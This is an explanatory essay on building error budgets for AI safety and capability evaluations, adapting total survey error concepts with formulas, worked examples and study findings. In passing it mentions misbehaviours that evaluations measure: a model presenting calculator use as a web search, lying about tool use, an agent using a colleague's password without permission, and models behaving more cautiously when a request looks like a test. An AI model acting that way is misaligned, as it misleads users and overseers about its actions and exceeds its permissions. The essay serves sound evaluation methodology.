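# Error budgets for AI safety evaluations, built with the methods of survey research

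## Survey error and the parts of an AI evaluation

An error budget lists the sources of error in an estimate, with the size and direction of each. Survey researchers have used such lists for decades, because the margin of error printed beside a poll usually covers only one source, chance variation in who was sampled. Tests of AI systems have the same gap. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software. An alignment evaluation tests how the system tends to behave, such as how often it deceives or helps with harm. Each produces a score, and readers want to use that score to draw conclusions about far more than the few hundred questions behind it.

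Total survey error is the whole difference between a survey's estimate and the true value in the population, from all causes. Lyberg and Stukel's *The Roots and Evolution of the Total Survey Error Concept* traces the concept's first building block to 1934, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman began to publish the theory of random sampling. The theory gives how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population, assuming a complete list of the population and a true answer from everyone sampled. Fieldwork seldom meets these conditions, and in the 1940s statisticians began to study how practice departed from them. W. Edwards Deming published a paper on errors in surveys in 1944, the US Census Bureau developed procedures for evaluating its own data, and in the early 1950s Morris Hansen and colleagues at the Bureau pioneered research on errors other than sampling error.

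In *Total survey error* (2010), Groves and Lyberg called the framework the central organizing structure of survey methodology. They also conceded that most surveys never do the extra work needed to estimate the separate errors, and they saw the framework's lasting value in the design stage, when a researcher balances costs against errors. Groves and Little (2011), in *Missing Conceptual Components, and Design-Based/Model-Based Viewpoints*, described the measurement of many components as burdensome and lagging. The framework has therefore worked better as a guide to design than as a complete account of measured errors, and anyone who applies it to AI (Messing has proposed the name "total evaluation error") should expect the same difficulty in measuring the components.

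### From a population to a published number

The official US figures on household income and poverty come from a yearly supplement to the Current Population Survey. Citro's *Chinks in the armor* gathers evidence on the errors in that survey and others like it. The survey is a convenient example for following one number through the steps that produce it.

Statisticians start with a concept, such as income, and turn it into questions. Specification error is the gap between the concept they meant to measure and what the questions capture. Citro adds a related problem, which is that the concept can go out of date. For example, the official measure counts money income, but US tax and transfer programs have changed since it was introduced.

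Researchers then draw their sample from a list called the sampling frame. Coverage error arises when the frame, or the way interviewers use it, leaves out part of the population or counts part of it twice. In March 2013 the survey's unadjusted count was 85% of the known population, and 61% for Black men and women aged 20 to 24. The list of addresses was nearly complete, and the missing people lived in households the survey reached. Statisticians then reweight the sample so that its totals by age, sex and race match the census, but this does not correct for differences within those groups, such as the tendency to miss poorer people of the same age and race.

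Researchers draw a sample from the frame, and sampling error arises because they drew these households and not others. Some of the households then refuse or never answer. In 16 Western countries, cooperation with ongoing surveys fell by about 3 percentage points a year from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. Other households answer but skip questions, so statisticians now impute a third of the income in the supplement, substituting a plausible value that often comes from a similar household. One evaluation that Citro cites found that the usual method of imputing earnings had lowered the measured poverty rate by an average of one percentage point. A low response rate does not necessarily bias an estimate, and a strenuous effort to raise it can increase the bias if it persuades only some groups.

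Measurement error is error in the answers respondents give. Researchers who matched survey answers to federal food assistance records in two states found that about half of the true recipients did not report the benefit in the supplement. Processing error comes from mistakes in turning answers into data, which includes coding a described job as an occupation, keying in numbers and correcting impossible entries. The last step, weighting and averaging, relies on a statistical model that may be wrong, and Citro lists this source of error separately too.

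The textbook section *The total survey error framework* divides survey errors into problems of representation, which concern whom the researcher talks to, and problems of measurement, which concern what the researcher learns from those conversations. Eliminating one kind of error does not make up for the other.

### Bias, variance and what a larger sample buys

The same textbook section asks the reader to imagine 1,000 repetitions of one survey, run in the same way each time. The 1,000 estimates scatter, and their average may lie away from the truth. Bias is the distance from that average to the true value, the error that would remain however often one repeated the procedure. Variance is the spread of the estimates around their own average. Mean squared error combines the two. With B for the bias from each source and V for the variance from each source,

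mean squared error = (B₁ + B₂ + …)² + (V₁ + V₂ + …).

The variances add this way when the sources vary independently; otherwise the formula also needs terms for how the sources vary together. The square root of the mean squared error, called the root mean square error, is in the same units as the estimate and gives the typical size of an error.

Biases are added with their signs, so they can cancel. A survey with a coverage bias of +4 points and a measurement bias of −3 points is off by 1 point on average. If a researcher removes the measurement bias by fixing the questions but leaves the sampling frame unchanged, the average error rises to 4 points.

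Sample size affects only the right-hand side, and only part of it. Suppose that half of a population holds some opinion and that a survey overstates the share by 3 points. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the standard error is 1.6 points and the root mean square error is 3.4. With 100,000 respondents, the standard error drops to 0.16 points and the root mean square error to 3.0. Surveying a hundred times as many people reduces the total error by only about a tenth, but it shrinks the reported margin of error from about ±3 points to ±0.3, even though the survey still overstates the share by 3 points.

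Variance, too, can resist a larger sample, and interviewers are the classic example. One interviewer reads a question in a doubtful tone, another hurries people along, and each habit touches every interview that the person conducts. The errors in those interviews are therefore correlated. Let k interviewers conduct m interviews each, and split the variance of a single answer into a part σ_b² that comes from differences between interviewers and a remainder σ_e². The variance of the survey average is then

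σ_b²/k + σ_e²/(km).

Adding interviews per interviewer reduces the second term but not the first. Suppose that ten interviewers conduct 100 interviews each and that differences between interviewers account for only 2% of the variance of an answer. The 1,000 interviews then carry as much information as 336 independent ones. If the same ten people conduct 200 interviews each, the figure rises to 402, and it can never exceed 500 however many more they conduct. Dividing the 2,000 interviews among twenty interviewers instead would raise it to 671.

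Whether the interviewers' habits count as variance or bias depends on what stays fixed when we imagine repeating the survey. They are variance if each repetition hires ten new interviewers, and bias if the same ten return every time. Either choice is valid, but an evaluator has to use one consistently, or the same error will be counted twice or left out of the budget.

### Two cases in which the truth became known

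Researchers usually run a survey because they don't know the true value, so they can rarely measure the survey's error. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with those counts for the first months of 2021. The largest, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May it overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses, was off by about 4 points, and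 its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Bradley and colleagues explain the result with an exact identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, or 0.00006 for some 255 million US adults. A ρ of about 0.011, tiny by everyday standards, is enough to produce the 17-point error with 250,000 responses, because the square root multiplies it by 32. For April 2021, Bradley and colleagues put the survey's effective sample size at less than 10, meaning that a random sample of ten people, with a standard error of about 16 points, would have been as accurate.

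The causes are only partly clear. The Facebook survey could reach only active users of the site, and its weights did not adjust for education or race, so people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Household Pulse was weighted on both, and its estimate was still off by more than ten points.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the survey, replied to an earlier draft of the study in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agreed that their survey overstated vaccination, but said they had built it to detect local changes quickly, and that a constant bias drops out of a comparison over time. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate on March 27 as well as their survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people, far more than the handful implied by the effective sample size. They also objected that the identity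 assumes true answers and leaves out measurement error. Their argument about trends is weaker, because the national error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so this bias was not constant. But they are right that one number cannot measure a survey's quality for every purpose, so an error budget applies only to one estimate and one use of it.

As in the American case, surveys in Germany and India had large errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for ages 18 to 59. In 29 of them, the error was larger than sampling error could explain, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points. For India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with 2,700.

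*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared the results of 608 US state-level races between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the races' final three weeks. The root mean square error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins imply. The 95% confidence intervals contained the actual result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

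Across all the races the errors centred near zero, so the polls favoured neither party overall, but polls of the same race tended to err in the same direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits each poll's error into a part shared by all polls of the race and a part specific to that poll. They estimated the average size of the shared part at 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential ones. Pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout affects all their polls together. Averaging twenty polls does not reduce this shared error, just as adding a thousand interviews does not reduce the error caused by an interviewer's habits.

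The Senate figures give a rough error budget. Simple random sampling would have produced a root mean square error of 2.0 points, but the actual error was 3.7. Sampling therefore accounts for about 29% of the mean squared error. If every Senate poll had interviewed four times as many people and nothing else had changed, the root mean square error would have fallen from 3.7 points to about 3.3.

### The same steps in an AI evaluation

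Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI assistant helps people who ask it for something harmful. The evaluator gives the assistant 500 harmful requests, 4 times each, for a total of 2,000 responses. Another language model grades every response and flags 95 as violations, a rate of 4.75%. The usual formula for a simple random sample of 2,000 gives a margin of error of ±0.9 percentage points. That formula treats the responses as independent, even though each request produced four of them, and it assumes no error from any source other than sampling.

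Each request is an item, meaning one question, prompt or task in an evaluation. The items come from a task pool, which serves as the sampling frame. The target population is all the tasks or situations the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. The model receives each item inside a prompt and often runs as an agent in a harness, which consists of the system prompt, tools and control loop around the model.

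| Step in a survey | Type of error | Step in an AI evaluation | How it could arise in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to measure | Specification | Decide what behaviour the score stands for | The definition of a violation includes facts that any encyclopedia prints |
| Build the sampling frame | Coverage | Assemble the task pool | The pool has no requests that unfold over several messages |
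| Draw the sample | Sampling | Choose the items and the number of runs | Another 500 requests from the pool would give another rate |
| Obtain responses | Nonresponse | Collect an output for every run | Some runs time out or return nothing |
| Ask and record answers | Measurement | Run the model with a given prompt and harness | The assistant refuses a request because its wording resembles a known test |
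| Code and edit answers | Processing | Grade the outputs | The grader flags a refusal because it quotes the request |
| Weight and average | Estimation | Combine the grades into a score | Rare and common kinds of request count equally |

Pollsters record a refusal as nonresponse, but in an AI evaluation that uses harmful requests, a refusal is a valid answer and usually the one the evaluator hopes for.

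Two entries rest on conventions, since each could arguably be placed elsewhere. One is grading, which counts as processing. Smith's tree diagram of error sources, *Total Survey Error*, puts coding, data entry and editing on the processing branch, and a grader does much the same work as a clerk who codes free-text answers. Grader error covers every fault in turning a response into a score, whether a person, a program or a judge (a language model that grades responses) makes it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, instead treat people who label data for AI systems as survey respondents. Their evidence also applies to graders. In one experiment they cite, people found more hate speech in the same tweets when the two questions about each tweet appeared on separate screens.

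Contamination, a model's exposure to test items or their answers in training or during the test, counts as measurement error. A contaminated model is like a survey respondent who has seen the questionnaire beforehand, because its response differs from the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Contamination could also be classed as a fault of the task pool, which then over-represents familiar items. Counting it only as measurement error keeps it from entering the error budget twice.

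The analogy with surveys is imperfect. A person who hears the same question several times remembers it, and the answers soon reflect memory or annoyance. An evaluator can restart a model from the same state as often as the budget allows, and so can directly measure how much its answers vary from run to run. Repeated runs help with only one source of error, because they all use the same item, prompt and grader.

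An evaluation of one model also has only one respondent. The 500 requests take the place of a survey's 500 people, and the evaluation estimates an average over situations for one system. One person's quirk has little effect on a survey of a thousand others, but a quirk of the model, such as greater caution whenever a request looks like a test, can shift all 2,000 responses in the same direction. The single grader is like an interviewer who conducts every interview (k = 1 in the formula above), so adding requests will not average out its tendencies.

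Evaluators seldom learn the true rate. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues could separate bias from variance in election polls because every race ended in a vote count. Nobody counts how often the assistant helps with harm once it is in use, or at least not with that precision. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the errors one at a time, by changing the items, the prompt or the grader and measuring how much the 4.75% figure changes.

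## Defining the target and checking the task pool against it

The 4.75% in the example comes from one grader's scores of one assistant's answers to 500 requests. Nobody can tell how wrong it is without knowing what it should estimate. The first step in an error budget is therefore to write down the property the evaluation should measure and the target population to which the result should apply.

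In the example, the target might be the share of users' harmful requests in a month to which this assistant gives practical help beyond what an ordinary reference book contains. The choice of denominator alone can change the number by orders of magnitude. If one request in 200 is harmful, a violation rate of 4.75% among harmful requests is a rate of 0.024% among all requests.

An evaluator should write this down before looking at any score. Someone who already knows the result may, even without noticing, adjust the definition of a violation until the figure looks acceptable, or describe the target to match the requests at hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, recommends that evaluators first settle why they are running the evaluation, then define what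 they want to measure and state what the definition leaves out. The guidance deals mainly with tests of capability, but the same order suits tests of behaviour equally well.

### Three targets

If an evaluator wants to know how much of an accountant's or a programmer's job an AI system can do, the target is capability across a field of work. The score should then be an average over the tasks in that field, weighted by the time people spend on them or by what they are worth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built its suite of software tasks with this kind of target in mind.

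A violation rate in ordinary use is also an average, but it weights each kind of request by how often users send it, so common requests dominate the result and a request that one user in a million would think of hardly affects it.

An evaluator who worries about catastrophe has a different target, the worst behaviour in rare, high-stakes situations. Averages are of little use for measuring this. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is too rare to change a violation rate rounded to a few decimal places, but an assistant that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

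One set of 500 requests will seldom serve all three purposes. Requests that experts wrote to be as difficult as possible may expose the assistant's worst behaviour but give a badly wrong estimate of its ordinary violation rate.

### The wrong property and the wrong tasks

Specification error means that the evaluation measures the wrong property, and coverage error means that it draws on the wrong tasks. If the evaluator could run every task in the target population, coverage error would disappear but specification error would remain. The pool would no longer lack requests that span several messages, but counting encyclopedia facts as violations would still make the violation rate too high.

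Mathematics tests can have both specification errors and coverage errors. Some benchmarks accept an answer only in a strict format, so a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong loses the mark. This is a specification error, because the score partly measures formatting. Other benchmarks reuse questions from exams that forbid calculators, such as the American competition AIME. Exam writers chose numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score may not carry over to problems with large numbers. This is a coverage error, and changing the scoring rule would not remove it.

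A pool can also contain items that don't belong. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), which adapts the survey framework to data from online platforms, gives the example of business numbers in a telephone list meant for reaching households. In a pool of harmful requests, the counterpart would be requests that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

Specification error is common in safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or only on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. A pass rate may be what the evaluator wants to measure. But if the stated property is harm, a response that insults someone should not count the same as one that helps to build a weapon, and halving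 the number of failures may not halve the harm.

### What 445 benchmarks define and how they choose items

The broadest evidence on both errors comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened these and passed 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark measures, where its items come from, how it scores answers and what evidence supports its claims.

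Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly 22% of all the benchmarks therefore had no definition, 37% had a contested one and 41% had a widely agreed one. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example. An evaluator is free to choose one definition of a contested term and state it, but an error arises when a reader interprets the score using a different definition.

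Bean and colleagues' findings on item selection bear on coverage. They report that 12.3% of the benchmarks used only convenience samples, which are items taken from whatever dataset is easily available, and another 27.0% used them in part. Together that makes 39.3%, although their recommendations give 27.0% as the overall figure. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks, and 7.0% drew all of them that way. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

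These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between categories deserve little weight. The review also covers conference papers only up to 2024 and leaves out the private evaluations that AI developers run before release.

### Benchmarks beside real work and real use

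A benchmark whose items come from a convenient source may still resemble the target population, but researchers have to compare the two directly to find out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) makes this comparison for 43 AI agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. The researchers sampled tasks from each benchmark and had a language model match each sampled task to entries in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and work activities. When two people checked 90 of the matches, agreement was about 90%.

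The benchmark tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples. Legal work, which is 70% digital, accounted for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering, which is 71% digital, accounted for 0.7%. Benchmarks with more tasks did not necessarily cover more occupational domains. The 12,251 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell in 8.7% of the domains, while the 220 professional tasks in GDPval fell in 47.8%.

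Whether this counts as coverage error depends on the claim. A benchmark of software bugs is a reasonable pool for a claim about fixing software bugs, but a poor one for claims about office work in general or the labour market.

A task pool can have gaps even within computing. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compares 1,530 tasks from real command-line use with the 241 distinct tasks in two versions of Terminal-Bench, a popular expert-written benchmark. Several everyday kinds of work, including managing cloud infrastructure and software containers, were severely underrepresented in Terminal-Bench.

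Benchmarks also only partly match how people use chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) draws six common uses from surveys and usage logs, including summarising, reviewing someone's work and structuring data, and identifies well-matched benchmarks for only four. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) reports that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, whereas users ask broader, practical questions and want structured explanations.

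Wang and colleagues suspect that the pattern arises because benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. The International Network similarly warns in its guidance that the decision to grade automatically pushes evaluators towards tasks a machine can score. If so, the missing tasks are the ones with vague goals and disputed answers, not a random subset, and a system may well do worse on them.

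### How much a gap in the pool matters

All of these comparisons measure how much of the target a pool leaves out. The resulting bias also depends on how differently the system behaves on the missing part. Let u be the share of the target population that the pool does not cover. The true average is (1 − u) times the covered mean plus u times the uncovered mean. An otherwise perfect evaluation of the covered part returns the covered mean. Subtracting the true average from it leaves

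coverage bias = u × (covered mean − uncovered mean).

Suppose the pool in the example covers 70% of the harmful requests that users send, and the other 30% are of kinds it lacks, such as requests spread over several messages. Assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the assistant's true violation rate is 2% on covered requests and 6% on uncovered ones. The overall true rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%. The evaluation returns 2%, and the formula gives a bias of 0.3 × (2 − 6) = −1.2 percentage points. Testing ten times as many requests from the same pool would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

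A large gap in the pool causes no bias if the system behaves the same way on the requests the pool covers and the ones it misses. If the behavior differs enough, even a small gap can cause a large bias. A pool that missed only 3% of requests would produce the same bias of −1.2 points if the assistant violated the rules on 42% of the missed requests.

The evaluator can often estimate from usage records what share of requests the task pool misses, but has no data on how often the assistant fails on them. Without any assumption about that failure rate, the true overall rate in the example could be anywhere from 1.4%, if the assistant never fails on the missing requests, to 31.4%, if it always does. Experts might narrow the range by arguing that the missing requests are somewhat harder, but testing the assistant on some of them would narrow it far more.

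### Hazard lists, invented scenarios and real traffic

Alignment evaluators usually begin with a list of hazards and write prompts for each. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only risks defined in advance, with fixed triggers such as a standard set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new instances of known risks, and only two are designed to find risks that nobody had anticipated. Working from a list ensures that every listed hazard gets some prompts, but the list doesn't record how often each hazard comes up.

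Invented scenarios are richer than single prompts, and their builders often check whether they seem realistic. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 people rated scenarios produced by automated tools and by the researchers. Plausibility scored lower (3.86) than overall realism (4.10) because some scenarios were attacks designed to stress the model rather than typical cases.

Test scenarios are more realistic when they start from real conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took public records of people working with coding agents, cut each off partway and had a language model play the user from there. A second model compared each transcript with other real sessions and picked the more realistic one. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time and the untouched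 originals 43% of the time, so the continuations were about as convincing as real sessions. But the researchers steered every continuation towards a situation of their choice, such as a rejected password with a colleague's password nearby. Such situations may be rare in practice even when they are believable.

To get frequencies right, an evaluation should sample what users actually send. In June 2026 OpenAI published the largest test of this idea so far, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to and including that message, and had the new model write a reply in place of the old model's. A language model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. After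 the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the results with their forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the newest, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on these prompts with its behaviour in use.

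| Category | Violations on challenging prompts | Forecast from replayed traffic, per 100,000 replies | Actual rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

Violations involving violence were about 1,200 times as frequent on the challenging prompts as in use, and those involving sexual content about 60 times as frequent, so no single conversion factor would turn one set of rates into the other. Even the order changes, with violence two and a half times as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts but one-eighth as common in use. OpenAI does not present the rates on the challenging prompts as estimates of the rates in use.

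The traffic-based forecasts were much closer. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, 13 cases allowed a comparison with the challenging prompts. The traffic-based forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor was about as accurate on average, because many of the rates had barely moved. Replaying traffic helps most when behaviour changes, which is also when a forecast is most useful.

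The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the requests were now the right ones, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the test environment and the live product. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So once the test items came from real traffic, coverage was no longer the main source of the extreme errors. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the graders made both before and after release.

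Real traffic also has coverage gaps. The researchers left out business accounts, programmers who use the API, OpenAI's coding agent, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed their data to be used. The forecasts hold for the remaining conversations but may be poor for a company that runs the model as an agent on its own files.

Outside evaluators have no access to such traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. By replaying 100,000 of these conversations, they predicted ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agent work as for the others. Poor coverage is a likely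 cause, since about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and few resembled agent work. Poorly simulated tools may also have contributed.

In the same study, Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by their behaviour on WildChat and compared the ranking with one from Petri, a tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. For the 11 models in both, the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. A pool that gives a badly wrong estimate of how often a behaviour occurs may therefore still be good enough to rank models by how often they do it. Sheahan and Carroll also offer another explanation for the agreement. Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case neither ranking reveals much about rare, serious ones.

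### Reweighting by category

If an evaluator knows how common each kind of request is in use, the pool doesn't need to have the same mix. The evaluator calculates a violation rate for each category, multiplies it by the category's share of the target population and adds up the results:

reweighted rate = P₁y₁ + P₂y₂ + …,

where P is a category's share in the target population and y is the violation rate on its items.

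Yu and colleagues provide the data for a real example. They took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused four kinds of request in a safety benchmark, and looked up how common each kind is in WildChat. If every request the model did not refuse counts as a violation, the violation rates were 2.2% for self-harm, 4.9% for hate, 19.4% for violence and extremism, and 15.2% for sexual content. The plain average is 10.4%. Sexual content made up 86% of these four kinds of request in WildChat, so weighting by actual use raises the average to 15.4%.

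From the same inputs, the expected number of violations per 100,000 requests of any kind is about 1 for self-harm, 7 for hate, 150 for violence and 900 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print different figures for the last two, which do not follow from their inputs.) In use, sexual content would produce six times as many violations as violence, even though violence looks like the model's worst category on the benchmark alone.

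Reweighting assumes that the items in a category resemble the requests of that category in real use. A similar assumption failed in the household survey described earlier, which missed poorer people within each group. Sen and colleagues list the error that reweighting introduces or leaves behind separately, as adjustment error. This error can be large, as OpenAI's data show. Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to fit, for each category, a relationship between violations on the challenging prompts and violations in use, which is a more flexible correction than a weight. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a rate of 12.1 per 100,000 for violence, close to the actual 13.7, but it predicted 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the actual rate was 11.4.

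Weighting cannot correct for a category that has no items, because the formula requires a violation rate for that category and the evaluator has none. Scaling up the weights of the other categories to cover the gap amounts to assuming that the missing requests have the same average violation rate as the rest. In the example, this would extend the 2% estimate from 70% of requests to all of them, and the bias of −1.2 points would remain.

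The evaluator has to collect some of the missing requests, but a modest number can reduce the error substantially. Suppose the evaluator tests 500 requests, with one response each. If all 500 come from the covered kinds, the standard error is 0.6 points, the bias is −1.2 and the root mean square error is about 1.4. If 400 come from the covered kinds and 100 from the missing ones, and the evaluator weights the two results 70 to 30, the standard error rises to 0.9 points. But the bias is gone, provided that the 100 are typical of their kind, so the root mean square error falls by more than a third.

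### When the evaluator wants the worst case

Many people who test AI systems for safety would object to a representative pool, because they are looking for the worst thing a system will do and nearly all of the pool's items would be about homework and recipes. OpenAI's researchers agree that replayed traffic cannot serve this purpose. They do not expect their method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. They still use adversarial tests for such risks.

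If the aim is to show that a failure can happen, the objection is right. One transcript in which an agent uses a colleague's password without permission proves that the agent will sometimes do so, wherever the scenario came from. The evaluator only needs to show that the situation could arise outside the test.

When a search finds nothing, the evaluator still needs a target population, which now consists of the situations in which the system's tools and permissions would let it do serious harm. Suppose that an agent behaves well in 500 difficult scenarios, all of which pressure it with a threat to shut it down. This supports no conclusion about how it would behave if it found a password or received instructions from another agent. To check coverage, the evaluator lists the situations in this population and marks each one that has no items. How common each situation is no longer matters much,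 but whether the list is complete does.

The objection also fails once the evaluator publishes a percentage. A violation rate of 17% on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before depends on how hard someone looked for such prompts. The rate can be used to compare two models on the same prompts, but it does not measure how often anything happens outside the evaluation.

Evaluators can sometimes search for rare failures and estimate their frequency in the same study. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for it. Suppose a filter marks 1% of traffic as risky, and the evaluator draws 5,000 conversations from the marked traffic and 5,000 from the rest. If the model fails in 50 of the risky conversations and none of the others, the estimated failure rate across all traffic is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. A plain random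 sample of 10,000 would have contained about one failure, too few to learn much from. The estimate depends on the quality of the filter, because the unmarked 99% of traffic could contain many failures that 5,000 draws would miss. If the new model has tools that the old one lacked, past conversations will contain few requests that need them, so the evaluator will have to write such requests.

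## Sampling error: how many tasks and how many runs

Even if the task pool matches the target population, a different sample of 500 requests from it would have given a rate somewhat different from 4.75%, as would four new answers to each of the same requests. The evaluator's intended conclusion determines how much of this random variation belongs in the error budget.

### These questions, or all questions like them

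*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the questions similar to those. The two estimates may be almost the same, but they need different uncertainty intervals. The interval for benchmark accuracy reflects only how the model's answers vary from run to run, while the interval for generalised accuracy must also include the error from the choice of questions.

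Keller and colleagues ran 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. It gave much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions. It was valid for generalised accuracy, which covers similar questions too, although running each question several times gave a narrower interval. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence that they differ in generalised accuracy remains weak.

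A developer who only wants to know whether an update broke anything on last month's 500 requests can treat them as a fixed set and doesn't need to generalise. But a claim about how the assistant treats harmful requests in general also covers requests that nobody has tested, so it needs the wider interval.

Keller and colleagues also fit a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences. In its simplest form, the model treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and assumes that the difficulties come from one common distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, the model gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy. It also estimated each question's difficulty, and these estimates had little relation to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. The extra precision depends on the model's assumptions. If the difficulties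 follow a different distribution, the interval may be narrow and wrong, though NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

### Variance between items and between runs

Let pᵢ be the probability that the assistant violates the rules on request i. Some requests are more likely than others to draw a violation, so pᵢ varies across requests, with variance σ_item². A response to request i scores 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its score varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this variance over all requests is σ_run².

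A response's distance from the overall mean is the request's distance from that mean plus the response's distance from the request's own average. The latter averages zero on every request, so the two distances are uncorrelated and their variances add:

total variance = σ_item² + σ_run².

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. If the evaluator runs n items K times each, the average score has

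variance = σ_item²/n + σ_run²/(nK).

The formula has the same form as the one for interviewers, with requests in place of interviewers and runs in place of interviews. It leaves out the variance that prompts and judges add.

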